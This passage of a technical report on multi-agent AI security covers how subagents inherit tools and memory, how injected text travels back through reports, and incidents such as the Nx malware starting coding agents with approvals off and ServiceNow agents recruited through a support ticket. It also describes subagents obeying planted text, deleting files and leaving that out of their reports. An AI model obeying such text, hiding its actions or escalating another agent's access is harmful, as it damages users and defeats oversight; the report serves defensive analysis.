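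Cai and colleagues repeated their attacks with five other models: MiniMax M2.5, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2-Codex. All five reproduced the main behaviours. The researchers conclude that the weaknesses are in the harness and that changing the model does not meaningfully improve security.

That is convincing for memory, because the harness copies the parent's text before the subagent's model runs. It is less convincing for obedience, because models in the experiments by He and colleagues differed widely in how often they followed a system prompt that openly described harm. One reproduction per model can't show such differences, and all five models are at least several months old. A better model may refuse more often, but it would still have access to whatever the harness gives it.

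### OpenClaw since the demonstrations

Cai and colleagues reported the problems to the affected developers before publishing. OpenClaw's current rules address some of them. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent tool reference*, an ordinary subagent now starts with a clean conversation unless its parent asks for a copy, and a subagent at the lowest level can't cancel work that belongs to another session. A subagent attached to a chat thread still copies its parent's conversation by default, so a rule planted in the parent can reach it.

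A subagent in OpenClaw gets much of its parent's access to tools. OpenClaw first applies the tool policy of the parent or of the agent type that the parent has chosen. It then removes a fixed list of tools, including those for scheduling work and for sending messages to other sessions, but the shell is not on that list. The list is the same whether the subagent's task is to look up a function or to rebuild a server. The person who runs the system can add a stricter allowlist for all subagents.

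OpenClaw has also relaxed one of its restrictions. In October 2026, it removed the listed tools even from subagents that run as persistent sessions visible to the user. By late November, OpenClaw's *Sub-agents* said these sessions were exempt because a person can type in them as in any other session. The parent's sandbox restrictions still apply. The exemption makes sense while the user is watching a session, but the session persists after the user stops watching.

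### Hermes and Agent Zero

Cai and colleagues compared OpenClaw with Hermes and with Agent Zero, another open-source system. In the versions they examined, neither Hermes nor Agent Zero offered subagents that hold a continuing conversation with the user. A subagent received a prompt for one task and stopped when it finished. This design ruled out the demonstration in which one subagent, following instructions in its own chat, terminated another. It also limited inherited memory to whatever the parent put in the prompt.

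Subagents in both systems could also work from outdated information, and neither system formally matched a subagent's tools to its role. Cai and colleagues judged tool access harder to attack than in OpenClaw, because outsiders had fewer ways to interact with a subagent and Hermes asked the user to confirm certain dangerous commands. But they attributed most of this advantage to missing features rather than deliberate security design. If so, the protection could disappear as the products add features.

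The developers of Hermes designed its limits on subagents and commands with security in mind. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) examined the source code of its July 2026 release and found that it gave a subagent only tools that its parent also had. According to a comment in the code, a "subagent must not gain tools the parent lacks". Hermes also blocked six tools for subagents and let up to three subagents run at once. It had 47 patterns for recognising dangerous commands, and twelve more for commands that it blocked even if the user had switched approvals off.

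The rule prevents a child from having more access than its parent, but it doesn't limit the child to the access its task needs. By October 2026, a parent model in Hermes couldn't choose a child's tools. Each child received all the toolsets enabled for its parent, except for a few blocked tools. Nous Research explains that this stops the model from giving a child capabilities that the parent lacks. However, the model also can't give a child fewer tools when its task needs fewer. An intersection, as in Grida's specification, would keep the child within its parent's access and still allow the model to restrict it further.

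The prediction that protection would weaken as the products grew has partly come true. Between July and October, the default limit on concurrent subagents in Hermes rose from three to ten, and the turn limit for each rose from 50 to 250. If each subagent independently obeys planted text at the invented rate of 2%, the chance that at least one in a full batch obeys it rises from about 6% to 18%. The higher turn limit also gives a compromised subagent more turns to do damage.

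Agent Zero's subagents have their own conversations, but according to Agent Zero's *Multi-Agent Cooperation*, every agent can use a shared store of memory, knowledge, extensions and skills. If an attacker can get text into that store, a subagent with an otherwise clean conversation may retrieve it, even after the agent that saved it has stopped.

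## How can a compromised subagent influence its parent and other agents?

A tool list limits a subagent's actions but not the content of its report. The parent uses that report to decide what to do next, and it usually has more authority than the subagent. An attacker who controls a subagent with few privileges may therefore be able to use the parent's privileges.

### The return path

Suppose the documentation subagent can only read files and fetch web pages. The main agent asks it how to use a library, and the subagent fetches a page that an attacker has altered. According to the page, the library needs an additional package, which the attacker wrote. The subagent repeats this claim in its report. The main agent then adds the package to the project, installs it and pushes the change to colleagues. The subagent had no permission to edit, install or push anything, but the page it read led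 the main agent to do all three.

In terms of the blast radius, the main agent now belongs to the set of agents that the attacker's text reaches, so the attacker may gain everything the main agent can do. Keeping the subagent read-only still helps, because the attack now has to succeed twice. If s is the probability that the subagent passes on the attacker's text, and a is the probability that the parent then acts on it, the chance of harm through the parent is

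$$s \times a.$$

If the subagent could edit and push code itself, the attacker would only need the subagent to obey. The parent's permission checks also apply to any action the parent takes because of the report.

A malicious report can contain an order or a false statement. Anthropic wants Claude to treat a subagent's report as information, so a well-trained parent should ignore an order in it. But the parent delegated the question because it didn't have the answer, so it will normally use the answer it gets, even if that answer is false. A model that followed the instruction hierarchy perfectly could still install the attacker's package because a report falsely described it as the right one.

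Delegation also changes the evidence the parent can judge. If the main agent had opened the page itself, hidden text or an oddly worded passage might have made it suspicious. Instead it receives a clean statement from a subagent it chose for the job. However, the subagent may also leave out the attacker's text because it seems irrelevant to the question. With nested subagents, both effects can occur at each layer. In an interactive Claude Code session, a subagent waits for reports from any subagents it has started, and only the top subagent's summary reaches the main conversation. That summary may not show which page a claim came from.

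A subagent can also mislead its parent by leaving something out of its report. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes a run in which a user wanted a summary of Python advice from a local page. The page also contained a planted instruction to delete a file. One subagent fetched the page, deleted the file and returned the summary. Another subagent, assigned to verify the work, fetched the page, confirmed the summary and carried out the same deletion. The orchestrator, the agent coordinating them, accepted both reports, and its final answer didn't mention the deletion. A single case doesn't show how often this happens, but it shows why a second subagent may be a poor check if it runs the same model and reads the same page.

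### When a report redirects the work

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) examines what subagents send back to the orchestrator in three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. It distinguishes the content that subagents return from information about the work itself, such as error messages and progress reports, which the orchestrator uses to decide which agent should act next.

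In their attacks, Triedman and colleagues hid a false error message in a file or web page. The subagent that read it reported the error as if it were genuine, so the orchestrator gave the job to an agent that could run code. The researchers call the subagents confused deputies because they make an attacker's request look like the output of a trusted agent.

The table shows how often each system ran harmful code, averaged across models. The comparison columns cover three older styles of indirect prompt injection and a direct request from the user.

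| System | Page with a false error | Older injections | Direct request |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 0% | 26% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 64% | – | 1% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 58% | 1% | 6% |
| Crew AI | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 45% | 0% | 50% |

For AutoGen, a simple average of the published rates for each model gives 67% to 77%, which is higher than the published averages, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. The difference between the columns is much larger than this discrepancy. GPT-4o never ran the harmful code when asked directly, but it did so in 58% to 90% of runs, depending on the system, when a web page led it to.

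Triedman and colleagues distinguish this attack from indirect prompt injection, but it fits the broad definition of Greshake and colleagues because the attacker plants text that a model later retrieves. Older injections had near-zero success on these systems, but an attack that looks like an ordinary obstacle can work much better. Such an attack exploits the orchestrator's ability to try another method after an error, which also helps the orchestrator finish legitimate jobs.

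Some agents recognised the danger, but the system still ran harmful code. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent wrote warnings next to the malicious code and then reported success to the orchestrator, which told it to run the code. In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to produce anything harmful. The file-reading agent then wrote a harmful script, with a comment warning against running it, and a third agent ran it. A subagent's refusal does little to prevent harm unless the agent that decides what happens next learns of it and accepts it.

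These tests used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and their smaller versions, all of which are now old. Among these models, a more capable orchestrator wasn't necessarily safer. When Crew AI opened a malicious local file, it executed the code in 68% to 70% of runs with GPT-4o as orchestrator and in 30% to 48% with GPT-4o mini.

### Do models trust other agents too much?

An attacker can also use one agent to reach another that has tools the first one lacks. In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues tried to make 18 models install malware in three settings. In the first, the user asked for it directly. In the second, the instruction was hidden in a document that the agent retrieved. In the third, an agent without a terminal read the document and passed the command to an agent that had one.

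All 18 models installed the malware when another agent asked, compared with 17 when the user asked and 15 because of the document. In the two settings that involved a document, the user still received a correct answer to their question, so nothing looked wrong.

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models apply weaker safeguards to requests from other agents. Only three models could show such a difference, because the other 15 failed every test. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 resisted instructions in a document but obeyed instructions from another agent. Of the three, only Llama 4 also refused instructions from the user.

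A model counts as "vulnerable" here if it installed the malware at least once in up to 18 attempts, so a model that did so only 5% of the time would have about a 60% chance of being counted as vulnerable. But repeated attempts probably don't fully explain the effect, because one of the six attack prompts worked on all 18 models when it went through another agent, while the best prompt for the document attack succeeded 78% of the time.

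The cause is less clear. Lupinacci and colleagues argue that they isolated trust between agents as the only relevant factor, but the agent's role and the wording of the request changed along with the sender. The agent with the terminal had the sole job of carrying out instructions it received, and it got the bare command without the manipulative text around it. The experiments by He and colleagues, in which subagents completed nearly every harmful task their parents delegated, don't settle the cause either.

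A further test with three of the models shows that the success of an attack through another agent can depend on the receiving agent's tools. When the receiving agent had a tool meant only for checking a network connection, the attacks through the user and the document still worked. The attack through another agent failed because the receiving agent picked out the network address it needed and dropped the rest. All three models ran the malicious command again when that tool was replaced with one that had an option for running other programs.

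### Measurements on newer models

*Agent-Canary-Mas* (Liu, Gai and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Terra, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax-M3 as agents in OpenClaw. The agents cooperated on simulated tasks in areas such as finance and healthcare, using three protocols (A2A, ANP and BCS) to find other agents and exchange results. In each test, one legitimate agent in the group supplied something misleading, such as an approval it had no right to give. The study compared each run with a matching harmless one, for 975 pairs in total.

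The researchers measured separately whether the attack worked at the point of entry and whether it then changed the outcome of the task. The second measure is close to *a* in the formula above. The success rate at the point of entry was often 90% or higher, but the share of those successes that led to harm ranged from 7% to 100%.

Of the five kinds of attack, the closest to a misleading report was a message that claimed more authority than its sender had. These messages got past the first step in 79% to 100% of tests. The table shows how often they then caused harm.

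| Protocol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GLM-5.2 | MiniMax-M3 |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| A2A | 88.9% | 91.7% | 90.5% |
| ANP | 12.6% | 7.1% | 19.4% |
| BCS | 47.5% | 98.7% | 74.1% |

The protocol made at least as much difference as the model. GLM-5.2 had the lowest rate in the table under one protocol and the highest under another, so a model that contains an attack well in one system may not do so in another. When agents stopped an attack, they rechecked the task's limits, demanded evidence or wrote small scripts to test a suspicious claim. Liu and colleagues suggest reasons for the differences between protocols but didn't test them.

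By contrast, attacks on routing, which decides which agent receives a message, worked at the point of entry in only 48% to 67% of tests under ANP and BCS, but 93% to 100% of those successes led to harm. The false errors that Triedman and colleagues used also worked by changing which agent acted next. Later agents have little chance to correct a mistake if the task never reaches them.

These results come from simulations in which the attacker already controlled a member of the group, so they don't show how often a web page would take over a subagent. The same model ran the agents and judged the outcomes, so the judge could make the same mistakes as the agents. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports a 31% success rate for instructions that pass from one agent to another in messages. That rate isn't directly comparable with Liu and colleagues' results, because many of the attacks they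 tested misled agents without giving them an instruction.

### Shared files, memory and messages

Agents can influence each other without going through a parent, most simply through a shared file. If one subagent writes planted text into the repository, another may later read it as an ordinary project file. Giving each subagent a separate working copy prevents this only until someone merges the copies.

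Shared memory can carry text further and for longer. A Claude Code subagent with persistent memory can keep its notes for one project or for all of a user's projects. Anthropic recommends project notes as the default because a team can share them through version control. If a subagent saves a false claim from a web page in its project notes, the claim can end up in the system prompt of a colleague's copy of that subagent, even if the colleague's machine never fetched the page.

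*Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) showed early on that planted text could spread through such channels by itself. The text included an instruction for each agent to copy it into the agent's own output. In a chain of agents that each saw only part of the earlier messages, the attack succeeded about 20% less often than when every agent saw the full history. Text that didn't copy itself rarely got past the second agent in such a chain.

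Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of agents that talked in pairs. From one compromised agent, the injected text spread to all ten agents in the smallest town in about five turns and all 50 in the largest in about eleven. This happened only when the text could make the agents' memory system rate it as important. Otherwise, the agents stopped retrieving it and it stopped spreading. These tests used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 and are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how much the spread can depend on the way a system selects memories.

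A compromised subagent can also influence other agents by messaging them directly. Claude Code gives background subagents a messaging tool by default, and a subagent with this tool starts with a list of any other named agents in the session. It can also message a finished subagent, which restarts that subagent with its earlier conversation and tools. In an interactive session, the restarted subagent then reports to the subagent that restarted it. A compromised subagent may therefore be able to get another agent to use its tools for the attacker.

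A subagent treats messages from the agent that launched it as normal directions for its task, but no agent's message can grant approval or change the subagent's permission settings. An attacker can therefore use messages to misuse another agent's existing authority, but not to expand it. In auto mode, the classifier allows messages between cooperating agents by default, so protection depends mainly on its checks of the recipient's actions. The documentation subagent can't send messages because it has only its two tools.

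Some systems let agents control each other as well as communicate. In demonstrations by Cai and colleagues, one OpenClaw subagent terminated its sibling.

### Marking and checking reports

When a subagent returns its report, Claude Code adds a header to mark the text as subagent output and warn the parent that any instructions or claims of approval in it carry no authority from the user. A background subagent's report arrives inside a notification that Claude Code marks as an automated event. These labels should help the parent reject orders and especially false claims of user approval. But the header doesn't identify the web page or file that a claim came from.

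Claude Code also scans the report before the parent reads it. If text in the report imitates the harness's output or the start of a new turn, the scan inserts a backslash so that the model reads it as ordinary text. The scan adds a warning line if the report imitates one of the harness's tags or mentions settings that bypass permission checks. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* lists imitation of system messages as one way for an agent to gain undue trust. A harness is well placed to counter this because it can check text against the format of its own messages.

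The scan never removes or rewords anything. According to Anthropic's documentation, it doesn't judge whether content is malicious and isn't a substitute for restricting what a subagent can reach. A scan for patterns can't determine whether a report about a library has a good reason to mention permission settings, or whether a normal-looking claim about a package is false.

Lee and Tiwari's results are another reason not to rely on labels alone. They put the sending agent's name in front of each message so the recipient could tell it didn't come from the user. This reduced the attack's success rate by only 5%. Adding an instruction never to modify the user's request brought the success rate down to 3%. Today's models may make better use of such labels, since developers now train them to distinguish sources.

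According to Anthropic, auto mode also uses the classifier to check the delegated task before a subagent starts, each action that needs review, and finally the subagent's full history and report. Unlike the scan, the classifier can assess behaviour. If a subagent with a shell tried to upload private files while looking up a library, its commands could reveal this even if its report didn't mention it.

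The classifier doesn't receive tool results such as the contents of web pages. A malicious page therefore can't manipulate it directly, but the classifier also can't compare a report with the page it came from. It doesn't receive read-only lookups such as file reads and searches either, so it has little behaviour to judge when a subagent is read-only. A separate scanner examines incoming tool results and flags suspicious content before the model reads it, which may stop some attacks before they reach a report.

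If the final review raises a concern, Claude Code still delivers the report to the parent, with a security warning at the top. The parent then decides how much of the report to use. This avoids discarding useful work after a false alarm, but the protection depends on the parent heeding the warning.

Liu and colleagues tested a stricter approach, in which a guard checks what each message may be used for. The guard can let an agent use a result as data but not as permission for an action, and this restriction still applies when the result passes to another agent. On finance tasks with MiniMax-M3, the guard reduced the attack success rate at the point of entry from 86.1% to 53.8%, and the share of those successes that led to harm from 65.5% to 31.2%. Multiplying these averages gives a rough estimate of the overall rate of harm, which fell from 56% to 17%.

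Under ANP, agents still accepted 93% of the messages that claimed too much authority, but none of those messages led to harm. An attack can therefore get into an agent's context without succeeding if something outside the model limits what the text can authorise. The guard also interrupted some legitimate work. The share of test pairs that finished fell from 99.8% to 95.1% on average, and to 77% in the worst category.

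After a successful attack through the return path, the parent's log may show only that the parent made the harmful change. Liu and colleagues tested whether an automated investigator could identify the agent responsible, using a score that penalises both missed culprits and false accusations. The investigator scored 29.7% with the protocols' own logs and 95.5% with records that linked each message to the agent that relied on it and to the change that followed. For the documentation subagent, a comparable record would connect the new package in the project to the subagent's report, and the report to the page the attacker altered.

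## What has happened in deployed products?

Attackers have used AI coding agents against the people who run them, but in the best-documented attacks no subagent inherited privileges from a parent. Instead, malicious software started an agent with the user's rights, or an attacker got into a company's release process through an agent that read text from strangers. The clearest example of authority passing between agents in a commercial product is a researcher's demonstration on ServiceNow, not an attack on a customer.

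### Malicious software that starts an agent

In July 2025, an attacker added a destructive prompt to the Visual Studio Code extension for Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the project's build configuration contained a GitHub access token with overly broad permissions. The attacker used the token to commit code to the extension's public repository, and version 1.84.0 automatically included that code. According to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025), someone who claimed responsibility said the first change was proposed on 13 July. Amazon released version 1.84.0 on 17 July.

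JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) explains that the added code called Amazon's command-line agent on the user's machine and asked it for commands to wipe the computer and the user's cloud resources. Because the extension itself supplied the prompt, the agent would have received it as a request from its user, not as tool output. The agent would also have had the user's access to the machine and to any cloud account the user was logged in to.

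The attacker's syntax error stopped the code from running, and AWS found that it had changed nothing in customers' systems. AWS replaced the credentials, removed the code, released version 1.85.0 and told users to stop using 1.84.0. SC Media reports more than 964,000 installations of the extension, but that is the total since launch, not the number of people who received the altered version.

A similar method worked a month later, when attackers began publishing malicious versions of Nx, a widely used tool for building software, on 26 August 2025. They published them on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. *s1ngularity* (2025), by the cloud security company Wiz, traces the attack to an automated GitHub workflow that could run text in the title of a proposed change as code. The attackers used this flaw to steal a publishing token. This step was ordinary code injection and didn't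 require a language model to read the title.

When a developer installed a malicious version, a script collected passwords, keys and access tokens and published them in a repository under the developer's GitHub account. The script also looked for the command-line agents Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q. If it found one, it started it with approvals switched off and told the agent to list files that might hold secrets. The agent ran with the developer's rights and login.

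According to Kaspersky's *Serious NX build compromise*, the attackers published their versions over about two hours, npm removed them about two hours later, and the owners of Nx revoked the stolen token an hour after that. GitHub hid the repositories of stolen data on the morning of 27 August, but by then anyone could have copied them.

Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that more than 1,700 users had secrets leaked. An attacker then used stolen GitHub tokens to make public over 6,700 private repositories belonging to at least 480 accounts, two-thirds of them organisations. In a third wave, two compromised accounts were used to expose over 500 repositories from a single organisation. Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub had removed the first repositories. That share fell to about 5% after GitHub revoked tokens in bulk.

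The AI agents contributed little of this. About half of the victims had at least one of them installed, and some of those installations lacked working credentials or credit. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Almost a quarter of Gemini's runs failed because its default settings confined it to its working folder. In many other runs, the agent searched only Nx's own folder and returned 14 or 15 harmless files. The agents helped steal data in under a quarter of cases. The roughly 20,000 files they found contained fewer than 100 unique valid secrets, while the whole attack leaked more than 2,000.

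One reason is that the script already had the developer's rights, so starting an agent gave it no new access, just as a compromised parent gains no authority from a child with equal rights. The agent offered a more flexible search that might escape detection, but Wiz notes that it was also less reliable. The figures are for the tools of August 2025, and a current agent would probably search more competently. In those figures, the folder limit stopped about the same share of Gemini's runs as refusals did of Claude's, even though the malware had switched approvals off.

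### An agent that read strangers' text

Prompt injection played a larger part in the case of Cline, a coding agent. In December 2025, its developers set up an automated workflow in which Claude read each new issue (a bug report or request) on the project's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and Claude could run shell commands. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) calls this "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

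The workflow's GitHub permissions let it read the repository and write to issues, but not push code. But it shared a cache, a store of files kept for reuse, with the workflow that published Cline's nightly releases. An attacker who could run commands in the first workflow could plant files in the cache for the second workflow, which had the publishing credentials, to use later. Someone who reviewed only the agent's listed permissions would have underestimated how much damage it could do.

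Adnan Khan, a security researcher, reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026. Cline didn't act on the report until Khan published the finding on 9 February. It then removed the workflows within 30 minutes. While replacing its credentials, Cline deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. On 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The only functional change was a script that installed OpenClaw on the machine of anyone who installed the package.

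The altered version was available for about eight hours. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* cites the security company StepSecurity's estimate of roughly 4,000 downloads. Cline found no sign that anyone had taken user data, and its editor extensions were unaffected. The article explains how an attacker could have obtained the token through prompt injection, but it doesn't identify who took it or reproduce the injected text. The evidence for the injection is therefore weaker than the evidence for the theft and the unauthorised release.

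Cline also states that OpenClaw poses no security risk. This understates the risk, because OpenClaw is an agent that can run commands and users hadn't asked for it. However, the added script only installed the program.

Cline revoked the token and released a clean version the same day. It stopped using AI to triage issues and decided that any future automation of this kind would be read-only, without a shell. It also stopped using the shared cache in workflows that hold publishing credentials, and it replaced long-lived npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a specific workflow run and commit. The last two changes would help even if another agent followed instructions injected by an outsider.

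A case from 2026 did more damage inside one company. An attacker took over an active session with an AI coding assistant, stole GitHub tokens and spread Shai-Hulud, a self-copying program, through about 100 repositories. The incident-response firm Mandiant described the intrusion in September, and The Hacker News covered it in *Attacker Hijacks AI Coding Assistant Session, Spreads Shai-Hulud Across About 100 Repositories* (2026).

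Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, adds that the victim was a company selling online software and that the hijacked assistant had recommended a poisoned Python package. Once installed, the package stole the tokens along with source code and other secrets. The attacker later poisoned one of the company's own packages, which caused a second infection. Trent's account doesn't suggest that a subagent took part. But the attack depended on the assistant recommending a poisoned package, and a compromised documentation subagent could mislead its parent in the same way.

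### An agent that recruits a stronger one

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run IT support and other internal services. Its AI product, Now Assist, lets agents find each other and share work. In 2025, Aaron Costello of AppOmni, which sells security tools for such software, showed that an attacker could exploit this feature with text in a support ticket.

Costello used two of ServiceNow's standard agents, one that reads and categorises tickets and another that can read, create and update records. Costello then created a user who could open tickets but couldn't read anyone else's, and planted instructions in a ticket from that user. When an administrator asked the first agent to categorise the ticket, it recruited the second, which copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the attacker's ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other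 tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator's role and to email data out of the company.

Both agents ran with the rights of the administrator who started the conversation. ServiceNow's access rules would have stopped the attacker from opening the confidential ticket directly, so this is a confused deputy in Hardy's sense. It is also a partial case of authority passing between agents, because the recruited agent received the administrator's rights from the conversation but had its own tools. Giving the first agent few tools therefore did little to limit the damage, because it could use the second agent's.

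Three ServiceNow defaults made the recruitment possible: the standard language models supported discovery, agents on the same channel belonged to one team, and each published agent was visible to the rest of its team. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the finding was alarming because "it's expected behavior". ServiceNow confirmed to Costello that it intended the agents to work this way and updated its documentation instead of changing the product.

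The company's position has some merit, since customers can change these settings and Costello's attacks worked only when the tools could run without a person's approval. But AppOmni reports that agents often end up in a shared team without their users realising it. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults, recruitment would be off until customers switched it on where they needed it. AppOmni sells a product that detects this kind of attack, which gives it a reason to stress the danger, but ServiceNow has also confirmed the finding.

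Costello recommends requiring human approval for powerful tools and separating agents into teams by task, so that a harmless agent can't recruit a powerful one. Limiting the recruited agent to permissions that both agents had would also have blocked the theft, because the first agent couldn't update records. But this limit would defeat much of the purpose of recruiting another agent.

The same weakness can appear without a second agent. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, July 2026) describes how hidden text in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for managing software projects, could make a coding agent fetch sensitive data with the developer's permissions.

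### An agent that changes another's settings

Many developers use more than one coding agent on the same project, for instance to have one review the other's work. Each agent keeps its settings in files, some of them in the project's folder, where other agents can write. In *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, published on Embrace The Red in September 2025, security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated how this can be exploited.

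In the demonstration, planted text took control of GitHub Copilot, which then added a malicious MCP server to Claude Code's configuration. The next time the developer used Claude Code, it loaded that configuration and ran the attacker's code. Copilot could also alter Claude Code's standing instructions, and Claude Code could then loosen Copilot's restrictions.

Rehberger had earlier shown that an injection could make Copilot edit its own settings and switch off approvals. Willison (2025) observes that well-designed agents had since stopped modifying their own settings, but that running several agents together made such attacks possible again. Microsoft told Rehberger that the new demonstration wasn't severe enough for an immediate fix, though it might improve its protections. In March 2026, Kaplan (2026) tested the same technique in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents*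 and found that it still worked.

The developer starts both agents, so neither inherits privileges from the other. The attack works because the second agent treats a file written by another agent as the developer's own configuration. This is a failure of provenance, as in the relabelling of delegated tasks. Rehberger mainly recommends that agents ask before writing to configuration files and that each agent's settings be harder for other agents to reach.

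Criminals have exploited the same weak point without hijacking an agent. According to Trent, malware in the Shai-Hulud family has added hooks to Claude Code's settings so that the malware's code runs whenever a session starts. Removing the infected package doesn't remove the hooks, because the settings are stored elsewhere.

### When version pins failed

In September 2026, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* showed that pinning a plugin to an exact commit didn't reliably protect users of Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot or Gemini CLI. Each harness requested the pinned version but never checked that the code it received was that version. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could deliver different code, and the harness would still report a correct installation.

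Claude Code and Codex also update plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could replace a harmless plugin that a developer installed long ago. AIR points out that plugins inherit the permissions of the person running the agent. This differs from inheriting permissions from a parent agent.

*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic fixed the fault in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. As of 21 September, Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google didn't plan one for Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. In an older version of Claude Code, pinning the documentation plugin would have given the developer in the running example little protection against someone who took over the plugin's repository.

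The "millions of agents affected" in AIR's headline are agents with the flaw, and the exploits were AIR's own proofs of concept. AIR sells a plugin marketplace and so benefits from doubts about public ones, but the fixes by Anthropic and OpenAI support its finding. Attackers who publish their own malicious skills don't need a flaw like this, and Trent cites an analysis that confirmed 157 such skills among nearly 100,000.

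### Comparing the cases

Only the ServiceNow demonstration involves authority passing from one agent's task to another agent. The OpenClaw flaws that let a sandboxed parent start an unsandboxed child are more direct examples of faulty inheritance, but the advisories describe vulnerabilities, not attacks. No attack through a subagent's inherited privileges is known, but this is weak evidence of safety because ordinary logs may not reveal one.

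| Case | Entry point | Authority used | Confirmed harm | Response | Inheritance between agents |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Amazon Q, July 2025 (attack) | Overly broad GitHub token | User's, had the code run | None | Credentials replaced, version 1.85.0 | No, an extension was to start the agent |
| Nx, August 2025 (attack) | Code injection in a GitHub workflow | Developer's | Over 1,700 users' secrets leaked, over 6,700 private repositories exposed | Packages removed, tokens revoked | No, malware started the agents |
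| Cline, February 2026 (attack) | Stolen npm token, exposed by a workflow open to prompt injection | Cline's publishing rights, then each developer's | OpenClaw installed without consent, about 4,000 downloads | Workflow removed, new publishing system | No, a package installed the second agent |
| Hijacked coding session, reported September 2026 (attack) | Active AI assistant session | Stolen GitHub tokens | Code and secrets stolen, about 100 repositories infected | – | None reported |
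| Copilot and Claude Code, September 2025 (demonstration) | Text planted where Copilot reads it | Developer's | None | No immediate fix | No, the agents shared a folder |
| ServiceNow, November 2025 (demonstration) | Text in a support ticket | Administrator's | None | Documentation updated | Partly, the user's rights passed on but the tools didn't |
| Plugin4Shell, September 2026 (demonstration) | Control of a pinned plugin's repository | Developer's | None | Fixed in Claude Code and Codex | No, the plugin inherits from the user |

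## Which designs limit what a subagent is allowed to do?

A harness can refuse a tool call no matter why the model requested it. A limit enforced this way still holds after an attacker has taken control of a subagent, if the harness checks every call and the subagent can't change the limit. It restricts what the attacker can do through the subagent, but doesn't make the model less likely to follow injected instructions.

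### Attenuation step by step

To limit a subagent's rights, the harness calculates them before the subagent starts. Grida's specification gives a subagent only the rights that its parent has and its own definition also lists. The subagent therefore can't exceed its parent's authority, but this offers little protection against a malicious plugin, because the plugin's author writes the definition. A main coding agent usually has shell access, so a plugin that requests it for a subagent will usually get it.

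A safer calculation adds a set that the plugin's author doesn't control. Let P be the parent's rights, D the rights the plugin requests, and U the rights that the developer has approved for this plugin. The child's rights are

$$C = P \cap D \cap U.$$

Suppose someone takes over the documentation plugin and publishes an update that requests much more access than before. The harness would work out the subagent's rights as follows.

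| Action | Parent has it | Updated plugin requests it | Developer approved it | Subagent gets it |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Read source files | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fetch pages from the library's documentation site | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fetch pages from other sites | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Run shell commands | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Search the company's issue tracker | No | Yes | Yes | No |

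The harness stores the last column where the subagent can't write to it. If a web page then causes the subagent to request the shell to run a command, the harness checks the stored rights and refuses. If the subagent starts a helper, the harness repeats the calculation with the subagent's rights in place of P, so the helper can't have a shell either. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) applies the same rule to skills that call other skills.

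The subagent gains no rights beyond these while it runs. If its job turns out to need more, *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) recommends a new grant from an independent authority, rather than treating the extra rights as delegated by a parent that never had them.

Overlaps are easy to compute for tool names and harder for rights with a scope. Permission to read one customer's case is narrower than permission to read all support records, but the harness has to know how to compare the two. Budgets need extra care. A parent with 100 calls left could give each of 20 children a limit of 100. No child would exceed its parent's limit, but together they could make 2,000 calls. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* therefore requires the children's budgets to add up to no more than the parent has left:

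$$\sum_i B(c_i) \leq B_{\text{remaining}}(p)$$

### The capability registry

Cai and colleagues propose a central registry of what each subagent may do. When a parent starts a subagent, it registers the tools and other resources that the subagent's role needs, along with any operations such as starting or stopping agents. The parent can't register anything it lacks, and nobody can change the entry afterwards. An interception point then sends every request to the registry, which rejects anything outside the entry. A subagent can be permitted to stop only its own children, and each such permission names the agent it applies to.

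Their soundness theorem states that a subagent b can never use more than its registered resources φ(b), which are those its role needs:

$$\text{Access}(b) \subseteq \phi(b) = \tau(\rho(b))$$

This follows almost directly from how the registry makes decisions, so the theorem's usefulness depends on two assumptions: every action passes through the interception point, and someone has defined the roles correctly. The first fails if a subagent starts a script, because the script can open files and network connections without making a tool call, bypassing the registry. The second fails if, for example, the entry for a "researcher" includes a shell. An attacker then gets a shell even though the theorem holds.

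Cai and colleagues explain how the registry would have stopped their demonstrations on OpenClaw, but they report no implementation or measurements. Fixed entries stop a subagent from gaining more access through persuasion, but they also prevent anyone from withdrawing a single right while the subagent is running. A parent that discovers a malicious plugin would have to stop the subagent altogether.

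### Working versions of the same idea

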